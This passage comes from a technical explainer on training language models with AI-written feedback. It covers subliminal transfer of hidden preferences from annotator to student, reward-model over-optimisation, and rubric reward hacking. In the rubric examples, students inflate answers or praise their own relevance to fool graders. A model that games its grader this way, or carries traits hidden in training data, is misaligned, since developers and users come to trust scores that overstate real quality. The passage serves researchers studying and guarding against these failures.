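Kim and Choi explain these results with a covariance. For each text c that the student writes, d(c) is half the difference between the two annotators' scores, after rescaling within the group of eight. The student's own leaning, k(c), is how much more probable the text becomes when the student's weights move slightly towards preferring the first animal. To a first approximation, one training step changes the measured transfer S by

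ΔS ≈ η Σ d(c)·k(c)

Because d averages zero within each group, the sum is the number of texts times the covariance of d and k. The trait changes only if the annotator's preference is for texts already linked to the trait inside the student. In this invented example, two annotators have equally strong preferences, but for different texts.

| Text | Student's leaning k | Same-model annotator d | d·k | Other-model annotator d | d·k |
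|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| B | +1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| C | −1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| D | −2 | −0.2 | +0.4 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Sum | | | +1.0 | | 0 |

In the experiments, the annotators' preferences affected how they scored trivial features of the text. They favoured invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and each animal prompt made them favour either larger or smaller numbers. Most of these number preferences remained when the annotator was told that it hated the animal, so mentioning the animal mattered more than the attitude towards it.

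Annotators built on other models had similar tilts, but on different texts. On the same texts, the correlation between their preferences and those of the student's own model was at most 0.12. Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any of the 46 combinations when the annotator came from the other model family, or in 16 tests with 8-billion-parameter annotators, half of which belonged to the student's own family. Pooled over the 46 combinations, the effect was 0.002 with the other family's annotators, with an interval that includes zero, and 0.016 with the student's own model.

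The account is better at explaining transfer than at forecasting it. The match between d and k, measured before training, correlates at about 0.5 with the transfer in each combination, but it can't predict the outcome of an individual run. The student's leaning changes as it learns. When Kim and Choi recalculated the leaning at saved points during training in four combinations, the account gave the right direction of change in 59 of 60 intervals.

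### Whether the effect depends on LoRA

Most experiments with number sequences on open models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap and common form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original weights W₀ fixed and learns an addition made from two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

In LoRA, the rank r limits how many independent directions the weight update can use, and α scales the update's size. Nief and colleagues found that the transfer of animal preferences was weak at very low ranks, peaked at a middle rank that depended on the animal, and faded at high ranks. It disappeared under full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. They concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA.

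Their main evidence comes from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, mostly with animal preferences and 10,000 training examples per dataset. They saw no transfer in Llama 3.1. They couldn't examine the strongest original results, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

In *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data*, Feng (2026) replied directly to Nief and colleagues, who had used the same learning rate (the size of the training steps) at every rank. Feng tuned the learning rate for each rank and used much more data, up to a million examples for full fine-tuning. The trait then passed at every rank and under full fine-tuning. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) also found transfer under full fine-tuning, in the much smaller model Pythia-160M.

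The effect therefore doesn't require LoRA, but Nief and colleagues' other finding, that it is fragile, still stands. When they removed the system prompt that the student had seen in training, the wolf share fell from 50.4 to 12.9 percent. The effect can also require a lot of data. When Feng used the teacher's sequences as preferred answers and the base model's as rejected ones, training on about 26,000 pairs left the student near its starting point at every rank, while training on about 250,000 passed on the trait.

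### Transfer between different models

Tang and colleagues tested the shared-base condition with pairs of small models that differed in at least one way, such as starting weights, training text or size. The students trained on number sequences. The first column of figures counts the runs in which the student preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did, and the second gives the median rise in the animal's probability among those runs.

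| Teacher and student | Runs above every control (%) | Median rise in those runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19 | 0.8 |
| Pythia, different sizes | 18 | 1.9 |
| Same OLMo model | 86 | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37 | 2.5 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14 | 2.5 |

In every condition, traits transferred between different models more often than chance would explain. Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared base, but it was usually far weaker without one. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

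When the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, the preference passed in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, including Qwen2.5 with Qwen3. This transfer may not be fully hidden, because in a related test from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one, almost none of the effect survived once the researchers removed animal names from the probabilities. An annotator's written comments and labels don't include these probabilities.

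Traits seem to pass between models more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. Tang and colleagues cite two studies from 2026, by Draganov and colleagues and by Aden-Ali and colleagues, in which preferences passed between model families through filtered prose. They point out that prose can carry much more meaning than numbers. Some of that transfer may therefore have relied on hints that the filters missed. This makes little difference to a developer, because refinements and critiques are also prose, and a filter could miss the same hints in them.

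### What this means for ordinary annotation

Reading the feedback can't rule out this kind of transfer. A pharmacist could approve every refinement as correct and clear, and the student could still pick up a preference from the annotator's choice of words. But this can happen only if the annotator already has an unwanted trait and the student responds to the traces that trait leaves in the feedback.

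The risk looks small for the hospital. Its annotator is a large commercial model, and its student is a small one, presumably with a different base. Magistrali and colleagues tested preference labels only between copies of one model, and Kim and Choi detected no transfer from scores when the annotator was a different model. Both studies also used scores based on how probable a text was, which reflect a model's leanings more directly than quality ratings do. The hospital's 20,000 items are few compared with the datasets in some of Feng's experiments. Transfer could still happen, since these tests would have missed a small effect.

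The risk is higher when the annotator and student share a base model. This can happen when a company uses its current model to annotate training data for a new version built on the same weights, or when a model scores its own answers, as Lee and colleagues had one do for helpful replies. Refinements call for more caution than labels here, because the student imitates text the annotator wrote.

Hu and colleagues describe learning from a prompted teacher as a form of context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if it had read a text that is no longer in its prompt. Self-distillation from critiques does this deliberately. Its teacher is a copy of the student that has the critique in its prompt, and any tendency the critique creates in that copy could pass to the student along with the correction.

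A developer can record which model wrote each piece of feedback and test that model directly for unwanted traits. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests that both measures may still work where inspecting the content fails.

Testing the student for one named trait may not be enough. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured 30 possible answers after training students on data from teachers with different preferences. A teacher that preferred emerald could make the student favour green more than emerald. In 75.3 percent of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's preferred one. With no transfer, that would happen about 97 percent of the time, so the trait did pass, often along with its close relatives. They studied only teachers and students with the same base model, using LoRA.

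A student can also acquire a trait before it shows up in sampled answers. In one of Feng's runs, the student's probability of saying "cat" rose steadily for a thousand training steps before the word began to appear in its answers. If the developer can read the student's probabilities, comparing them before and after training is a more sensitive test.

Hu and colleagues looked for the trait in the data. Their method, SALVE, searches for the system prompt that makes a dataset most probable for a given model. In theory, no prompt fits the data better than the one that produced it. On number sequences from animal-loving teachers, SALVE produced a prompt that named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts, compared with 7 for the best existing method. SALVE also named the trait in some datasets that had not changed the student, so a positive result doesn't mean training would do harm. It worked on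 real preference data too, but the researchers had selected those pairs to agree with a hidden prompt. An ordinary set of annotations might contain a much fainter trait, or several at once.

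## What happens when a student is trained hard against the copied judgement

Even an annotator with no hidden traits and few biases only approximates the expert's judgement, and heavy training pushes the student towards outputs that the annotator overrates.

### How the two scores part

Suppose the pharmacist wants each answer to include the warnings the patient needs, usually two. The annotator has learned from the exemplars that warnings are good, but not that an answer can have too many. These scores are invented.

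| Warnings in the draft | Annotator's score | Pharmacist's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 8 | 9 | 3 |

The student's early drafts contain two warnings at most, so the annotator and the pharmacist agree on every draft. Training makes drafts with more warnings more likely, and at first the answers improve. Once most drafts contain two warnings, the student can raise its score only by adding unnecessary ones. From then on, the annotator's score rises while the pharmacist's falls. A test on the early drafts would have missed this disagreement.

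Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this pattern carefully. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller reward models. They then optimised a student against each small model and tracked the score the large model gave the student's answers, which they called the gold score. The gold score rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

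They measured how far the student had moved from its starting point as d, the square root of the KL divergence between the two. When the proxy simply picked the best of n answers, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

and in reinforcement learning it followed

R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early improvement and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors cancel it. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The second peaks where log d = α/β − 1. Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance.

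Ordinary random error can't produce the fall. If the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, the expected true gain is a fixed share of the proxy's gain:

share = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

With equal variances, a 10-point rise in the proxy's score brings 5 points of real improvement. The proxy overstates the gain, but more optimisation still helps. As Gao and colleagues point out, a falling gold score must come from another kind of error, such as the annotator's preference for warnings.

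Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In this experiment, it worked no better than stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

More labels make it safe to train for longer, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

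√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL divergence from the starting model. Training past the point where K reaches about log M risks over-optimisation. For 20,000 comparisons log M is 9.9, and for 40,000 it is 10.6, so doubling the labels raises the achievable improvement by only about 3 percent. (This leaves out a factor for how well comparisons on one prompt inform another.) The formula closely fitted their experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. Their proof assumes that the developer picks the pairs without knowing how good the answers are, so it doesn't cover a developer who keeps collecting labels on the student's latest answers.

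### Why a grader goes stale

Because a reward model learns from the student's early outputs, its accuracy on those says little about how well it scores later ones.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) offers a remedy that needs no new labels. The developer periodically retrains the reward model on the old examples, giving more weight to those the current student is likely to write. The method improved results on summaries and chat, but it can't help much with a kind of output that the old examples don't include, such as a draft with eight warnings.

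Models that grade critiques have the same problem. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes how a scorer trained on early critiques can misjudge later ones, and proposes updating the scorer at every training step.

An annotator with fixed weights can also become outdated, because its exemplars were written about earlier outputs. The pharmacist's 20 comments deal with the faults of early drafts, such as missing warnings, and none shows what to say about an overloaded answer. Having the annotator score each output directly, as Lee and colleagues did, removes the reward model but keeps the old exemplars.

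### A test with a model in the expert's place

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) reports the most direct test of copied expert judgement under heavy training. A strong model stood in for the expert. The rewards came from a proxy grader, which was a copy of the student and much weaker than the expert.

In the first task, Qwen3-8B wrote stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as intended) and planned the best first experiment. Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert for this task. The expert wrote a detailed critique of each output before scoring it from 0 to 100.

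To find out how much improvement was possible, they first trained each student directly on the expert's scores. This took on the order of 100,000 gradings and raised the expert's score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They then measured every cheaper method by the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (score after training − starting score) / (best achievable score − starting score)

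A method that recovers 35 percent of the 39-point gap raises the story score by about 14 points. Recovering the same percentage of the gap on the plans raises the score by only about 6 points.

To improve the grader through its prompt, they repeated this cycle:

1. Collect the expert's gradings of the student's current outputs.
2. Write 10 or 20 candidate prompts from small samples of these gradings, each containing either a rubric or examples.
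3. Measure how well the grader agrees with the expert under each prompt, and keep the best three as a panel.
4. Train the student for 50 steps against the panel's average score.
5. Have the expert grade about 100 new outputs. If the score has clearly dropped, return to step 1; otherwise keep training.

The expert model wrote the rubrics by comparing its own gradings of ten outputs with the proxy's. For fine-tuning, the researchers instead trained the grader to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores, and updated it with new gradings every few hundred steps.

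| How the grader learned the expert's judgement | Stories, gap recovered (%) | Plans, gap recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No help beyond the expert's own instructions | 8 | 39 |
| One rubric for all tasks | up to 35 | about 35 |
| Five full grading examples | largely ineffective | largely ineffective |
| Separate examples for each task | about 35 | no improvement |
| Fine-tuning on critiques and scores | 80 to 100 | 100 |
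| Fine-tuning on critiques only | about 80 | not reported |
| Fine-tuning on scores only | over-optimised within 200 steps | not reported |

Prompting the grader with five graded stories is the closest match to few-shot annotation, and it worked badly. With some sets of examples, the grader's scores agreed well with the expert's at the start, but the student over-optimised against them sooner than against rubric-based scores. After the first round of training, new examples generally failed to restore the agreement. This is probably because five graded stories show the expert's verdicts on one kind of story, while a rubric contains criteria that still apply when the stories change.

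Rubrics also had limits. On the stories, nearly all the gain came in the first of four rounds. The student soon scored close to full marks on later rubrics, which left little for it to learn from. On the plans, the rubric did no better than the unaided grader, since the four-point gap between them amounts to less than one point of the expert's score. Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models may benefit less from explicit guidance, which fits the small gains from exemplars in the agreement studies.

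They also tried choosing outputs for the prompt on which the grader's scores varied most, or on which its scores differed most from the expert's. Neither method did better than choosing at random. This is evidence against building a prompt from the drafts on which the annotator and the pharmacist disagree, though a weak grader may be unable to use such examples. Two prompts built from the same outputs differed more than the selection methods did, so it may be more useful to write several prompts and test them all.

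The prompt methods used more gradings than they appear to. The story rubric drew on ten graded outputs at a time, but the whole run used about 3,000, mostly to compare prompts and check for over-optimisation. Fine-tuning needed at least 3,000 gradings to start and 1,500 more per round, which recovered about 80 percent of the gap on stories and all of it on plans. Full recovery on stories took 20,000 gradings to start and 10,000 more per round. Fine-tuning on a small number of gradings made the grader agree less with the expert than before, so 20 comments are far too few for this method.

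The written critiques mattered more than the scores. To test critiques alone, the researchers showed the grader the expert's critique of an output, had it write its own grading, and trained it to produce that grading without the critique. This worked as well as training on both critiques and scores. The grader trained on scores alone failed within 200 steps in every round, even though it received as much data as the most expensive version. However, it also predicted its score without writing out any reasoning first, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the failure came from losing the critiques and how much from losing the reasoning.

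A stale grader can go unnoticed until a student has trained against it for a while. In a further test, Ye and Benton trained a new student from scratch against the fine-tuned grader from each round. All the graders agreed with the expert about equally well on the untrained student's outputs, but after several hundred steps the later graders agreed better. The second- and third-round graders recovered the whole gap, while the first, which was fine-tuned only on the original student's stories, did not.

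These results come from two tasks, with one or two runs of each method, and changing only the random seed could noticeably change the outcome. The expert was a model with a fixed prompt, so its judgements were probably more consistent than a person's. The hospital's annotator would be stronger than its student, but this grader was only as strong as its student. The percentages therefore don't predict what few-shot annotation by a leading model would achieve. The experiment does show that good initial agreement can disappear within a few hundred steps.

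### Measuring whether the proxy still helps

A developer would like to know whether a grader is worth training against before paying for the training. Ye and Benton derive a measure of this from the student's training algorithm, a form of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples several outputs for each prompt and compares their scores. An output's advantage A is its score minus the average for that prompt, usually divided by the spread of the scores.

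Let π(y) be the probability that the student writes output y. The expert's average score for a prompt is

J = Σ π(y) R_exp(y)

One training step against the proxy makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If each output changes independently, then

Δπ(y) ≈ η π(y) A_proxy(y)

where η is the step size. Putting this change into the formula for J gives

ΔJ ≈ η Σ π(y) A_proxy(y) R_exp(y)

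The proxy's advantages average zero within a prompt, so subtracting the expert's average score from R_exp does not change the expected improvement. The improvement is therefore η times the average product of the two graders' advantages. Dividing that average product by the spread of each grader's advantages gives a correlation, which the researchers average over prompts.

Suppose the student writes four stories on one topic.

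| Story | Expert's score | Expert's advantage | Proxy's score | Proxy's advantage | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | +15 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 50 | +5 | 80 | +10 | +50 |
| C | 40 | −5 | 60 | −10 | +50 |
| D | 30 | −15 | 70 | 0 | 0 |

The average product is +25 and the correlation is 0.32. Training should raise the expert's score a little by favouring B over C, although the proxy gives the best and worst stories the same score. Comparing stories within a topic matters because some topics are easier than others. If two graders both score easy topics highly, their scores can correlate well overall even if they don't agree on which story about a topic is better.

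A positive correlation doesn't guarantee progress. It applies only to the student's current outputs and a very small training step, and it falls as training changes what the student writes. Outputs also change together because they all depend on the same weights, so a step that favours one long story makes other long stories more likely, including some longer than any in the sample.

Averaging over prompts can also hide a loss. Suppose the correlation is +0.3 on nine prompts where the expert's scores have a spread of 2 points, and −0.6 on a tenth prompt where the spread is 20. The average correlation is +0.21. But when the algorithm rescales the proxy's scores, each prompt's contribution to the change in the expert's score is its correlation times the expert's spread. The nine prompts add 5.4 and the tenth subtracts 12, so the expert's score falls.

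In practice, the estimate was too optimistic, mostly predicting improvement even while the expert's score was dropping. Ye and Benton suggest that gains come gradually, whereas a student that slips into incoherent or very long text can collapse within a few steps. The measure also needs around 1,000 expert gradings to be precise. Ye and Benton found it most useful for choosing between graders made in the same way, such as two rubrics.

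### When the rubric is the reward

Many developers now give the grader a rubric for each prompt and use the weighted share of its criteria that an answer meets as the reward:

R = Σ w·s / Σ w

where s is 1 for a criterion the answer meets and 0 otherwise, and w is its weight. Explicit criteria are easier to inspect than a single overall score, but a student can exploit them too.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with the cheap GPT-4o-mini as grader. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored the student on HealthBench-Hard, a set of health questions with rubrics written by physicians. The score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and fell to about 28 by step 600, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72. If GPT-4o-mini had only been lenient, it would have scored every version of the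 student too high by a similar amount, and the two scores would not have moved in opposite directions.

The remedy was to ignore a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick always raised the score. In a second experiment, on science questions, the stronger model's score fell from 67.5 percent to about 46 percent without this change and finished near 53 percent with it. Stopping training at the peak would have helped more, but finding the peak requires a better judge than the one used in training.

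*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes grader errors from flaws in the rubric. To measure grader errors, it reports the share of newly credited criteria that three leading models all rejected. With GPT-4o-mini grading medical answers, that share rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. When the grader gave credit wrongly, it had typically accepted half of a two-part requirement, treated something implied as stated, or accepted an answer that only addressed the right general topic. If a criterion asked for a warning about alcohol and the reason for it, the grader might accept the warning alone.

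Using a stronger grader didn't fix the rubric's flaws. The three leading models preferred the student trained with the stronger grader on 85.8 percent of prompts when they applied the rubric to medical answers, but they preferred the untrained student on 78.4 percent when they judged overall quality without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9 percent rewarded them for avoiding errors or unwanted content. That balance would explain why the answers grew longer and contained more false claims, though the researchers didn't change it to test whether it caused the decline.

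They also propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. The student writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer measures how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks as the student absorbs the rubric. With the weak grader, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the leading models' scores peaked. The gap measures only how well the student has learned the rubric, so it wouldn't reveal a rubric that rewards the wrong things.

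Rubric rewards can still produce gains that experts recognise. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights to write research plans, using a frozen copy of the same model as the grader. Machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the starting model's for 70 percent of research goals. That looks much better than the result from the rubrics for Haiku's plans, though beating the starting model is easier than achieving a large share of the possible gain.

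The source of the rubrics may explain part of the difference. Goel and colleagues had a model extract separate criteria for each goal from a published paper that had already addressed it, so the grader had information the student lacked. Ye and Benton's rubrics came only from the expert's comments on a few attempts. Goel and colleagues also penalised plans over a strict length limit, because early runs had produced much longer ones. The hospital's developer could similarly draw criteria for each question from the official product information and cap the length of the answer.

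It also matters which answers the rubric is based on. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes over-optimisation mainly to errors in ranking the best outputs. Ideal training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model weights each output's original probability by exp(R/β), where R is the output's score and a smaller β means a weaker penalty. With scores from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, an output scored 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one scored 0.5. Errors in ranking poor outputs hardly matter, because the student soon stops producing those outputs.

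They tested this by having GPT-4.1 improve rubrics by comparing pairs of answers. On health questions, students trained with the original rubrics beat a stronger reference model 21.7 percent of the time. Refining the rubrics with one pair of good answers raised this to 22.4 percent, with one pair of excellent answers to 26.5 percent, and with four varied pairs of excellent answers to 34.4 percent. GPT-4.1 also judged these comparisons, so the win rates probably overstate how much its rubrics helped, but scores on physicians' rubrics rose too. This gives the pharmacist a reason to comment on some very good drafts and explain what makes the best ones better.

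### Refreshing the grader during training

A fixed rubric can't cover every trick a student might learn. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) cite students that learned to praise their own answers as highly relevant, which often fooled the grader. At each step, their method has a model compare the student's current answers with those of an earlier version and turn the differences into new criteria.

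On AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, the student's win rate was 46.4 percent when trained with fixed human-written rubrics and 55.0 percent when trained with added criteria. Much of that difference came from longer answers. Adjusted for length, the win rate was 28.0 percent with the fixed rubrics, about the same as the untrained student's 28.2 percent, and slightly higher with the added criteria, at 30.4 percent.

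Other papers adapt rubrics for related reasons. *DR Tulu* (2025), which deals with models that research long answers, points out that a rubric written from a model's memory may lack the facts needed to judge what the student finds. *MetaRubric* (2026) tests the grader by deleting the passage that earned a credit and grading the answer again. Sometimes the credit remains, which means it did not depend on that passage.

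New labels help reward models in the same way. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) repeated the cycle of labelling, reward modelling and training four times, with a large reward model providing the labels instead of people. Over-optimisation shrank with each round but never disappeared, and the gains levelled off after the third. Training the reward model on labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones.

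Restarting the student from its original weights in each round was also safest. Students that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. Ye and Benton likewise found over-optimisation hard to reverse, which is why they checked for it so often. A developer should therefore save the student regularly and go back to an earlier version when the expert's score drops.

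Noticing the drop takes more expert time than writing 20 comments. Suppose the pharmacist's scores vary between drafts with a standard deviation of 10 points out of 100. If the pharmacist scores 20 drafts in each of two checks, the difference between the average scores has a standard error of about 3.2 points, which is as large as the whole decline in Yang and colleagues' medical run. With 100 drafts in each check, the standard error falls to 1.4 points.

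## Checking and correcting the feedback before training

An over-optimised student is hard to repair, so finding bad feedback before training takes less work than dealing with its effects afterwards. The pharmacist can't read 20,000 comments, so a developer has to spend a few dozen hours of expert time on the comments where review helps most, and have other models check some of the rest.

### Experts rework the model's drafts

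The most thorough approach is for an expert to revise every comment. *Multi-Level Feedback Generation with Large Language Models for Empowering Novice Peer Counselors* (Chaszczewicz, Shah and colleagues, 2024) does this for peer counselling, in which people without a clinician's training support others in distress. Novices need comments on their conversations, but supervisors rarely have time to write them.

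The researchers began by interviewing three psychotherapists, who had each supervised beginners for more than 20 years, and had them comment on a transcript as they would for a student. They built a feedback scheme from these interviews. The annotator first marks whether a helper's reply is appropriate. If it isn't, the annotator states the goal the reply should have served, picks the weak skills from a list of eight that includes questions, empathy and suggestions, and writes a better reply. The annotator may also praise particular skills.

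The researchers gave GPT-4 the definitions, a list of typical mistakes and examples whose feedback they had discussed with the supervisors. When it annotated a whole conversation at once, its feedback on the last replies was noticeably worse, so they gave it overlapping stretches of five replies instead. Two clinicians, each with more than ten years' practice, then reworked the drafts. The finished dataset covers 8,179 replies from 400 conversations, and 42 percent of the replies needed improvement.

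The researchers also checked the clinicians themselves. They recruited six, kept three after a trial, and dropped one more when the other two rated that person's feedback at 2.2 and 2.6 out of 5, below the "acceptable" mark of 3. A developer who hires only one expert has no other expert to rate that person's feedback.

Before settling on this arrangement, the researchers tested it by having each clinician write feedback from scratch on ten conversations and revise GPT-4's drafts for ten others. The clinicians then judged one another's work. They preferred the feedback based on drafts in 61.1 percent of cases, had no strong preference in 19.7 percent and preferred the feedback written from scratch in 19.3 percent. The feedback based on drafts had an average rating of 3.96 out of 5, compared with 3.54 for feedback written from scratch, and its ratings varied less.

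This could mean that drafts lead to better feedback, or it could reflect anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The simplest form of anchoring is less likely because the clinicians rated each other's feedback, so they weren't defending drafts they had approved. But both raters had worked with GPT-4's drafts and may have come to see its style as the norm. They also tended to add to the drafts, for example by naming a second goal, and a rater may prefer a fuller comment even if it identifies the same faults.

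In this comparison, two clinicians preferred the reworked drafts. Nobody rated untouched drafts, so the comparison doesn't show how many of GPT-4's mistakes clinicians removed while editing. Mistakes were easy to leave in, because a clinician could approve a draft on the editing form by pressing "submit" without changing anything.

Other experiments measured anchoring directly. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowdworkers label themes in excerpts from community conversations, such as people's reasons for getting vaccinated. When the workers saw no suggestions, a majority of them chose only 40 percent of the labels GPT-4 had chosen. When they saw GPT-4's labels first, the figure was 81 to 87 percent, depending on how the screen presented them. Telling workers that the suggestions came from an AI didn't prevent the shift. The workers were no faster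 with suggestions, but they felt more confident.

The suggestions also changed which labels people chose. They applied "basing decisions on data" to 4 of 200 excerpts when they worked alone and to 19 when they saw GPT-4's labels. A developer who graded GPT-4 against the reviewed labels would have greatly overestimated its performance, since its average F1 was 0.79 against those labels and 0.47 against the independent ones.

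A model's suggestions can influence experts too, though crowdworkers on a vague task may be unusually suggestible. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' topic labels matched a model's 43.9 percent of the time when they worked alone and 71.5 percent when they saw its suggestions.

Some of the extra agreement may be justified, because a model can point out something people overlooked. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) reports such cases from labelling speakers' attributes. In one, the model caught a clue that the human annotators had missed, an Italian speaker's remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian. The researchers kept this benefit and limited the anchoring by revealing the model's labels only after people had made their own.

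For part of the data, the pharmacist could work the same way, writing a comment before opening the annotator's draft. For the rest, the developer could measure the anchoring by planting 30 errors in the drafts and counting how many the pharmacist corrects. Some of these errors should be omissions, which are easier to approve by accident than false statements.

### Other models check the critiques

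When no expert can read every comment, other models can check the comments for mistakes. In *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a pipeline called MultiCritique and ran it on 32,100 answers to about 10,700 questions.

1. GPT-4 describes the task and writes criteria for a good answer. Except for mathematics and code, it also writes a reference answer.
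2. GPT-4, Claude Instant, Qwen 1.5 72B and InternLM2 20B each criticise the answer. They list every flaw separately, with its place in the text, a description, a suggested repair, the criterion it breaks and its severity.
3. GPT-4 reads all four lists together and sorts each claimed flaw into one of seven quality categories.
4. GPT-4 merges the accurate claims into one critique and corrects or discards the others.

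The critics don't see one another's work because, in early trials, the models anchored easily on other critiques, as people do.

Models trained on these critiques did much better than models trained on existing collections, including some that were more than eight times as large. The average gain was 21.5 percent on CriticEval and 22.5 percent on CriticBench, two tests of how well a model criticises answers.

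For reinforcement learning, Lan and colleagues also needed pairs of better and worse critiques. They ranked critiques by the total severity of the errors GPT-4 had found in them. A critique that makes one safe remark ranks well, because missed flaws don't count against it. GPT-4's judgements of the claims could also be wrong, so the researchers added a second filter to remove unreliable pairs. Four small models each used each critique to revise the answer eight times, and the researchers kept a pair only if the higher-ranked critique led to better revisions. A reward model scored the revisions, except in mathematics, where the researchers checked the final answers.

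Comparing critiques this way is fairer than counting how often a revised answer passes, because the same revisers follow both critiques and their own ability helps each about equally. Training on the surviving pairs added 6.3 points on CriticEval but only 0.5 on CriticBench.

MultiCritique removes errors that one model makes and another detects, but it can't remove errors the models share. GPT-4's several roles make this problem worse. If GPT-4 wrongly treats two medicines as safe together, the error can appear in both the reference answer and GPT-4's own critique, and GPT-4 then decides whether to keep another model's correct warning.

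Adding critics helps less than it seems, because they can miss the same faults. Suppose each of four critics misses 30 percent of faults. If they missed faults independently, all four would miss the same fault only 0.8 percent of the time (0.3⁴). But suppose all four miss the 20 percent of faults that depend on facts none of the models learned, and each independently misses one in eight of the rest. Each critic still misses 30 percent overall, but all four now miss the same fault about 20 percent of the time.

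In Schroeder and colleagues' data, GPT-4's labels matched Llama 3.1's with an F1 of 0.62, but neither model scored above 0.47 against people. A developer who took the models' agreement as proof of quality would have trusted theme labels that often differed from the human majority's.

Combined checks work better when they fail for different reasons, as in Qwen's consensus filter for mathematical steps. Asking the checking model a narrow question can also help. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrected labels made from sampled continuations. Such labels often credit a wrong step because the model repairs it later. They asked a second model only whether a later step had explicitly corrected the step being labelled, and if it had, they stopped counting that continuation as a success.

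The correction raised F1 against human labels by 3.3 to 16.4 points, depending on which model had written the continuations. A judge with 7 billion parameters did about as well as one with 14 billion. The correction did not fix the reverse error, where a correct step gets a bad label because the model made a mistake afterwards, since nothing in the text shows that the step was right.

An annotator can check its own corrections. Chaszczewicz and colleagues trained a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model on their 400 conversations. They replaced the original reply in the transcript with the model's suggested one, then scored the feedback by how likely the model was to call that reply appropriate. Clinicians compared the highest- and lowest-scoring feedback on 20 conversations and preferred the highest 63.0 percent of the time and the lowest 8.1 percent. Training on such pairs raised the clinicians'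 average rating of the worst 1 percent of feedback from 2.61 to 3.16 out of 5.

The hospital could send each refinement back to the annotator as if it were a new draft. This would catch a refinement that repeats the fault it was meant to fix, but not one that the annotator misjudges both times.

### Testing the annotator against several experts

An agreement rate means little until the developer knows how often experts agree with one another. In van den Burg and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 70B matched people's ratings of how informative a summary was only 35 percent of the time, but people matched one another only 32 percent of the time. On translation quality, the model matched people 17 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent between people, so it was clearly worse on that task than another person would have been.

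*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test that needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items. For example, three pharmacists and the annotator could each mark 100 drafts as acceptable or not.

The developer sets the first pharmacist aside and compares the annotator with that pharmacist on every draft. Whichever matches more of the other two pharmacists' labels wins, and a tie counts as a success for both. Over 100 drafts, 80 ties, 8 annotator wins and 12 pharmacist wins would give the annotator a success rate of 88 percent and the pharmacist a success rate of 92 percent.

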